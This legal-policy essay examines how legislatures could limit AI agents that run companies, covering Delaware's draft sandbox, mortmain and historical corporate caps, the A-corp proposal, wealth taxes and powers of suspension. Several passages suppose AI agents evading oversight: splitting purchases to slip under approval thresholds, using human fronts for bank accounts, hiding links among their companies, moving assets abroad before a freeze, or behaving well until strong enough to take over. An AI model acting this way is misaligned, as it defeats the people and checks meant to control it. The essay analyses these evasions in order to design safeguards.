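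Comer's fear is justified when an AI agent causes harm its owner could not have foreseen, at least if courts let the shield override the duty to add capital. It is less justified when the owner was fraudulent or careless. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez point out that the shield applies only to participants that follow the sandbox's rules, and that each AIC must tell its business partners when the test will end and how to complain. The draft also requires the AIC to name its member. These disclosures would help a supplier decide whether to give credit, but they would not help a pedestrian hit by the AIC's delivery robot.

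Comer also suspects that companies are shaping the rules to keep out competitors, according to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), an AI-written French summary of an Ars Technica report. Spotlight Delaware found it unclear whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the sandbox. But Norm Ai, which Nay founded and runs, leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. The firm's website presents the article by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez as the partnership's announcement.

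The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, reports that Norm Ai was valued at $1.2 billion in June 2026 and took part in the drafting. The article also says that an AI agent's contract would bind an AIC only if a compliance system could prove that the agent had authority, but the draft of 2 June contains no such condition. Norm Ai sells AI for legal and compliance work, so it could profit if new rules required AI-run companies to prove compliance. Nay's co-author would chair the committee that admits applicants. Neither of them is therefore a disinterested judge of whether the sandbox is safe, though this does not make Nay's arguments wrong.

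Outsiders would find the sandbox hard to check. The draft exempts records that applicants and participants submit from Delaware's freedom of information law, and Quinn says this raises a major question about the plan's transparency. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the end of the last test. If the sandbox started as late as the draft allows and ran for its full 30 months, that report could appear six months after the law had expired, too late to help legislators decide whether to extend it.

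## Limits aimed at a single capacity

Delaware's draft law would let AI agents run companies, but it would keep those companies out of banking and stop them from owning one another directly. Lawmakers have long let artificial persons exist while restricting one of the things they could use to grow. English kings tried to stop monasteries from acquiring land, and American states tried to keep business corporations small. Both attempts help show which limits might work on AI agents.

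### Land and the "dead hand"

When an English landholder died in the Middle Ages, the lord above him usually profited. The heir paid to inherit, the lord controlled the land while the heir was a child, and the land went back to the lord if there was no heir. A monastery never died, so a lord lost this income for good when a tenant gave land to one. Lawyers called ownership by religious houses mortmain, or "dead hand". A statute of 1279 banned gifts and sales of land to them and let the lord seize the land if a tenant ignored the ban. If the lord did nothing for a year, the right to seize it passed to the lord above him, and eventually to the king.

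In Hohfeld's terms, the statute created an exposure, because someone else had the legal power to take away land that a monastery acquired. The people most likely to notice a breach also had the most to gain from acting on it. But the Crown sold exemptions, and donors began giving land to friends who promised to hold it for the monks. Parliament extended the ban to these arrangements in 1391. If the law barred AI agents from owning land, an agent could likewise have a friendly human hold land for it. A legislature could borrow the medieval method of enforcement by giving part of the property to whoever revealed the arrangement.

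### Caps on American corporations

American legislators worried that corporations, which could also exist indefinitely, would accumulate capital as monasteries had accumulated land. Justice Louis Brandeis described their response in his partial dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*, a 1933 Supreme Court case.

| Limit | How it worked | When it disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | New York's 1811 law let manufacturing companies have at most $100,000 in capital stock | New York dropped its cap in 1890, Michigan in 1921 and Missouri in 1927 |
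| Purpose | Early laws listed the permitted businesses, such as mining or making glass | Permission for "any lawful purpose" became common after 1875 |
| Duration | Many companies could last only 20, 30 or 50 years | Almost half the states still had such a limit in 1903 |
| Debt | States capped how much a company could borrow | Almost half the states still had a cap in 1903 |
| Shares in other companies | States generally gave companies no power to hold them | New Jersey gave a general power in 1888 and removed its conditions in 1893 |

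Most of these limits were disabilities. A company had no legal power to hold a competitor's shares, so it did not face a fine for buying them.

The caps could be very low. Massachusetts allowed only $5,000 for a company that bred herring. But the caps applied to authorised capital, the amount a company could raise by issuing shares, so a company could often outgrow its cap by keeping its profits. A similar cap would do little to restrain an AI-run company that reinvested all its earnings. A limit on how long the company could exist would matter more, since it would force the company to hand its assets to its owners every few decades.

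### How competition between states removed the caps

Brandeis thought the leading industrial states gave up these limits because they had become futile, and that few legislators had decided the limits themselves were bad. A business that disliked New York's rules could register in New Jersey and keep its offices in New York. States competed for companies by relaxing their rules, in what Brandeis called a race "not of diligence, but of laxity". In 1892 New York's governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law, because the company would otherwise have registered there. By 1904 the seven largest trusts, together capitalised at more than $2.5 billion, were all New Jersey companies.

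This account has some gaps. Brandeis was a lifelong critic of big business, and his own footnotes suggest that the cost of industry mattered too. Pennsylvania raised its cap for iron and steel companies to $5 million in 1874, well before New Jersey's reforms, and some states kept their caps for more than 30 years after them. Lax rules could also hurt a state. Arizona and South Dakota sold charters so cheaply that they attracted fraudulent companies, and investors grew wary of any company registered there.

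Unlike the old caps, the Florida law in *Liggett* charged shops a yearly licence fee that rose with the number of shops an owner had. The owner of 100 shops in several counties paid $3,365 a year, while 100 independent shopkeepers paid $500 between them. The Court upheld the rising scale but struck down the higher rates for chains with shops in more than one county, because it saw no reasonable basis for them. Brandeis would have upheld both because he considered doing business as a corporation a privilege that a state could grant, refuse or sell at whatever price it chose.

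Florida's fee is a better model for AI-run companies than a cap in company law, because companies could not avoid it by registering elsewhere. A company registered in New Jersey still had to pay the fee for its shops in Florida.

### Present options

A legislature could restrict AI agents in at least eight ways without denying them every legal capacity.

| Restriction | Capacity it limits | Hohfeldian form | Who enforces it | Main way around it |
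|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control by a natural person | Running companies | Disability, if decisions without human approval are void | Courts and the state of registration | A human who signs without reading |
| Registration and readable records | Contracting | Duty | Regulators and courts | False or incomplete records |
| Identity checks | Contracting and using money | Duty on banks and payment services | Banks, which face penalties for lapses | Cryptocurrency, or a human who lends an account |
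| Caps on holdings | Owning property | Disability above the cap, or exposure to seizure | Registries and courts | Splitting property among companies |
| Taxes on holdings | Owning property | Duty to pay, and exposure to seizure | Tax offices | Splitting or hiding property |
| Minimum capital or insurance | Trading with limited liability | Duty | Regulators and insurers | Companies with too little at stake |
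| No ownership of other companies | Forming companies | Disability | Company registries | One AI agent managing several separate companies |
| Suspension or dissolution | All of a company's capacities | Exposure | State officials and courts | Moving money or software beforehand |

### A natural person in control

Hoel and Aguirre's proposal that natural persons should control AI systems has a partial precedent in company law. Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, as *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) points out, but its rules for LLCs are less strict. LoPucki got around even the rule for corporations by forming a Delaware corporation whose founding document replaced the board with an LLC.

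*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* would keep this difference between corporations and other firms. It argues that AI managers could create more value, but would allow them only in private firms that are not corporations. This would keep AI managers out of companies that sell shares to the public, but a private LLC run by an AI could still borrow, reinvest its profits and grow as large as its business allows.

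The effect of requiring human control depends on what the human has to do. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* (Rhee, 2026) suggests that owners approve specific matters, monitor the AI manager and keep the power to remove it. If a law required human approval for any purchase above $10,000, an AI agent that wanted $100,000 worth of servers could split the purchase into eleven orders of about $9,100 each. The law would therefore have to treat related orders as a single purchase.

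Requiring human approval for every decision would also fail. If an AI agent made 2,000 decisions a day and a human spent two minutes on each, reviewing one day's decisions would take about 67 hours, and the human would soon approve them without reading them. A workable rule would require human approval only for decisions that change how much the agent controls, such as borrowing, forming companies, running more copies of itself and changing who can dismiss it.

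A rule requiring human approval for borrowing would be stronger as a disability, which would make unapproved loans void, than as a duty. If the company only had a duty to get approval, an unapproved loan would stand and the company might pay a fine. Lenders would check for approval themselves if unapproved loans were void. But a void loan could hurt an honest lender whom the agent had deceived, so the law would need to provide an easy way to confirm that a human had approved.

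### Records that a court can read

A law could also require AI-run companies to register and to record their important decisions in a form a judge could follow. These records would help accident victims prove what the AI agent knew. But an agent that writes its own explanations can leave out the real reason for a decision. Kolt also warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work well for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions very quickly.

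Records of actions are more reliable than explanations, especially when someone else keeps the records. A payer who lies about why it sent $50,000 to a chip dealer would still find it hard to falsify the bank's record of the payment. But to use such records, investigators have to know which AI agent was acting.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp, the registered company that humans own and AI agents run, to solve this problem. They divide the problem into two parts. "Thin identity" connects an AI agent's action to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick identity" separates AI agents from one another by their goals, so that a penalty affects the one that misbehaved.

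They argue that thin identity is not enough because owners cannot watch everything. If a Wal-Mart employee murders someone, the law punishes the employee, who knew the plan and could easily have abandoned it. It punishes Wal-Mart only if the company ordered, encouraged or carelessly allowed the crime. Like the employee, an AI agent may be the only one that knows what it is about to do.

Thick identity is harder, as Arbel and colleagues show with two imaginary twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose people always blame Anna for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content when either gets what she wants, Anna can confess to Betty's crimes while Betty keeps the money. The law should therefore treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Copies of an AI system pose the same problem, except that there may be thousands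 of them and nobody can see their goals directly.

An A-corp would work in five steps:

1. A human registers the A-corp. A public registry names its owners, and a change of owner takes effect only when the registry records it.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a private key with which it can sign for the company.
3. The manager issues tokens, which are limited permissions, to other AI agents. One might be able to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100.
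4. A bank or supplier checks each signature and permission against the registry in a fraction of a second. Without a valid signature, the A-corp has legally done nothing.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the token to the manager's key, the A-corp and its owner.

In Hohfeld's terms, the A-corp holds the legal powers, and an AI agent can use them only while it has a key or token. An ordinary company can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not disown what its AI agents did with a valid signature, because the law would not recognise them as individual agents.

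In return for this traceability, the scheme lets A-corps own property, make contracts and take part in lawsuits, for two reasons. First, it is convenient for users, who can put, say, $5,000 into an A-corp instead of giving an AI agent their bank passwords, which limits what they can lose if the agent misuses the money. Second, an agent that could lose its computing power by paying damages would have a reason to obey the law and to share its key only with systems that have the same goals. The law could then reward and punish the company without anyone first having to work out how many AI agents were inside it.

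### Would the A-corp work?

The technical part is the most convincing, because web browsers already check the identity of websites with similar signatures billions of times a day. The legal precedent is weaker. Arbel and colleagues point to Wyoming and Tennessee, which recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that make decisions through software. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that recognised DAOs still need registration and human input.

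Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian cannot choose which company's robot hits her, and an AI agent can lie about its identity. Some customers want secrecy, and others would rather not ask. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for economically significant actions and require businesses to check that they do. A business that failed to check might share liability for any resulting harm.

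They say this would put no new burden on humans who buy things for themselves. That is doubtful, because an AI agent without an A-corp could claim to be human. An online seller would have to check every buyer or let dishonest agents through. The burden would be much smaller if the rule covered only large purchases of computing power, where sellers can afford to investigate their customers.

A signature also proves only which key somebody used. If a hacker copied the manager's key, the hacker could spend the A-corp's money, and the AI manager would have no legal remedy of its own. The claim that A-corps would develop consistent goals rests on untested economic reasoning. It assumes that AI managers are good enough at business for the careful ones to outlast the careless ones.

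On accumulation, the main difficulty is that A-corps help AI agents gather resources. Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that a misaligned system might behave well until it was strong enough to take over. They reply that lawful wealth is visible, so governments can confiscate it, and that other A-corps would defend a legal order they profit from. They also suggest taxing A-corps, banning them from critical sectors, and using licences to tie their permitted size to their record of trustworthiness.

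The tax would help regardless of the system's intentions. The licence has a serious flaw, because a system waiting for a chance to misuse its power would have a clean record and would get permission to grow. Visibility is an advantage over a secret wallet, but it helps only if officials act while they still can.

### Banks and payment services

American banks must already check each customer's identity well enough to reasonably believe they know who the customer is. Extending these checks to AI agents would make money harder for them to use without changing what they may legally own. In practice, this can matter as much as a limit on ownership. For example, an agent with no principal could hold a valid contract for servers but have no ordinary way to pay for them.

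Banks are good enforcers because they are few, have staff for the job and can lose their licences. But checking someone's identity when they open an account reveals little about who will control it a year later. An AI agent could pay a human to open the account and then run it with that person's password. Banks could look for payments made at machine speed or at all hours, but so many honest businesses now use AI agents that these signs would be weak evidence.

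Hosting companies and chip sellers could make similar checks. Arbel and colleagues regard access to computing power and American markets as chokepoints. An AI agent can keep its savings in cryptocurrency, but it still needs machines to run on, and a limited number of sellers handle the largest orders.

### Caps and taxes on holdings

A cap on what each company may own has the weakness of the old capital limits, because an AI agent can form another company. It also makes no distinction between a company that needs $50 million for a factory and one that is merely hoarding money. A tax that rises with size is more flexible. Suppose a state taxes AI-run companies each year on everything they hold above $10 million, at a rate of 25%. A company that reinvests all its profits then has

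wealth next year = *W*(1 + *r*) − 0.25 × [*W*(1 + *r*) − $10 million]

where *W* is its present wealth and *r* its return, provided that it is above the threshold. The tax eventually stops its growth if the return is low enough.

| Yearly return before tax | Level at which wealth stops growing |
|---|---|
| 10% | $14 million |
| 20% | $25 million |
| 30% | $100 million |
| 40% | Never |

A 25% tax is far above existing wealth taxes, which rarely exceed a few percent, but a company that earns more than a third of its wealth each year would still grow richer. A fixed rate would therefore restrain mediocre investors more than the highly capable AI agents it was meant for. Legislators could set higher rates for larger fortunes, but a company that expected this would have a strong reason to leave or to lobby against it.

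An AI agent with ten companies would get ten allowances of $10 million. At a 20% return, the group could reach $250 million before it stopped growing. To prevent this, the tax office would have to add together all the companies that one agent controlled, and the agent would have a strong incentive to hide the connection. A state could also adapt Florida's scale of fees, charging little for an agent's first company and much more for its hundredth, so that forming companies in bulk was no longer cheap.

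### Capital and insurance

Minimum capital requirements do little against an AI agent that splits its activities among many companies, as Zucca's abstract on Legal Theory Blog explains. Compulsory insurance works better against splitting because the required cover can depend on how dangerous an activity is, regardless of the company's size.

In the earlier example, an AI agent with ten $100,000 companies had no reason to spend $50,000 a year on a safety system that would prevent a 10% yearly chance of $2 million of harm. If the company running that risk had to carry $2 million of insurance, the insurer would charge at least $200,000 a year without the safety system and much less with it. The company would have to install the system or stop the activity, and any victims would receive full compensation.

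An insurer can charge careful companies lower premiums than careless ones only if it can check whether a company has the safety system. A defect in a model that many companies use could also bankrupt the insurer. Capital and insurance requirements make AI agents pay for the harm they do, which may slow reckless growth but does little to stop an agent with a safe, profitable business from getting rich.

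### Companies that own other companies

The old ban on owning shares in other companies would keep an AI-run company from building a chain of subsidiaries. Delaware's draft contains a narrow version, but companies could get around it by placing an ordinary LLC between two AICs. A full ban would block that structure because no AI-run company could own anything that owned another company.

American businessmen found a different way around the original ban. In 1882 the owners of about 40 oil companies handed their shares to nine trustees, who ran the companies together as the Standard Oil Trust, so none of the companies had to own another. An AI agent could manage 40 companies with 40 human owners who never met. A ban on ownership would therefore also need a limit on how many companies one AI agent could manage, and officials would have to decide whether 40 copies of the same model were one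 agent or 40.

The ban would also interfere with useful arrangements. Businesses use subsidiaries to enter foreign markets, share projects with partners and keep a risky new product from bankrupting the rest of the firm. The ban would hardly affect a small shop, but a large manufacturer that wanted an AI agent to run one of its divisions might have to reorganise.

### Power to suspend or dissolve

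A government that reserves the power to suspend or dissolve a company can put everything the company has at risk. Legislators have to reserve this power early. In 1819 the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not rewrite Dartmouth College's charter, because the charter was a contract. States responded by writing a power to amend or repeal into later charters and company laws. Brandeis applied the same idea when he wrote that a state could revoke corporate privileges unless it had promised otherwise by contract.

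Dissolving an AI-run company leaves its software running and its remaining money with its owners. Suspension would do more if it froze the company's accounts and its rented computers at the same time. An agent that expected a suspension could first spend its money on computers abroad, so officials would need to be able to freeze accounts without warning. Leibo and colleagues' proposal that courts "arrest" an AI agent's software would go further, but officials would have to find every copy. A state that depended on fees from AI-run companies might also hesitate to act against them.

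### Registration abroad

Other countries may offer AI-run companies easier terms. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a bill that would create a "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots could run without human shareholders. A human would still be responsible for its debts.

An American state has little control over who may own a company in Buenos Aires, but it can control what the company does locally. It could refuse to let foreign companies rent data centres or open bank accounts unless they named a human in charge and paid the same taxes as domestic ones. Arbel and colleagues expect such rules in a few major markets to push other countries towards similar standards. This is plausible for companies that need American customers. The rules would be much less effective against an agent that could earn money and rent computers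 elsewhere.

### What each restriction prevents and costs

The best restrictions would slow the growth of large fortunes without hindering people who use AI agents for ordinary work. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Restriction | Accumulation it prevents | Burden on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| A human who only signs the yearly filing | Very low | Low |
| Human approval of loans, new companies and new copies | Medium | Medium: delays and wages |
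| Registration and signed records | Low alone, but other limits depend on them | Medium: sellers must check them |
| Identity checks by banks and chip sellers | Medium, mainly for agents with no principal | Low: most customers already pass them |
| A cap on each company | Low | High for businesses that need costly equipment |
| A rising tax on all companies under common control | High, unless returns are very high | Low for small businesses |
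| Minimum capital | Low | Medium: hardest on new businesses |
| Compulsory insurance | Low | Low for safe work, high for dangerous work |
| A ban on owning other companies | Low to medium | Low for small businesses, high for large groups |
| Suspension and dissolution | High if officials act in time | Low until officials use it |

Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco helps show how much each limit would burden a small business run by an AI. The shop has human founders, a company card and less than $100,000, so identity checks and a tax that started at $10 million would cost it almost nothing. But requiring a human to approve every purchase would defeat the purpose of having an AI manager. An AI agent with $500 million in 200 companies would lose a large share of its profits to the tax, if the tax office could connect the companies to one another.

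The restrictions with the greatest effect on accumulation therefore depend on registration, which does little by itself. To tax common control, a government needs a record of who controls what, and to enforce a suspension order, it needs an address for the software. If a legislature adopted the tax without registration, it would collect mostly from honest companies.

Legislators would also have to define an AI-run company. If the tax applied only to companies without a human in charge, an agent with $25 million could avoid millions of dollars a year in tax by paying a human manager $100,000 to approve whatever it suggested. Taxing every large company would remove that incentive, but the tax would also fall on companies that use little AI, and their owners would have good reason to oppose it.
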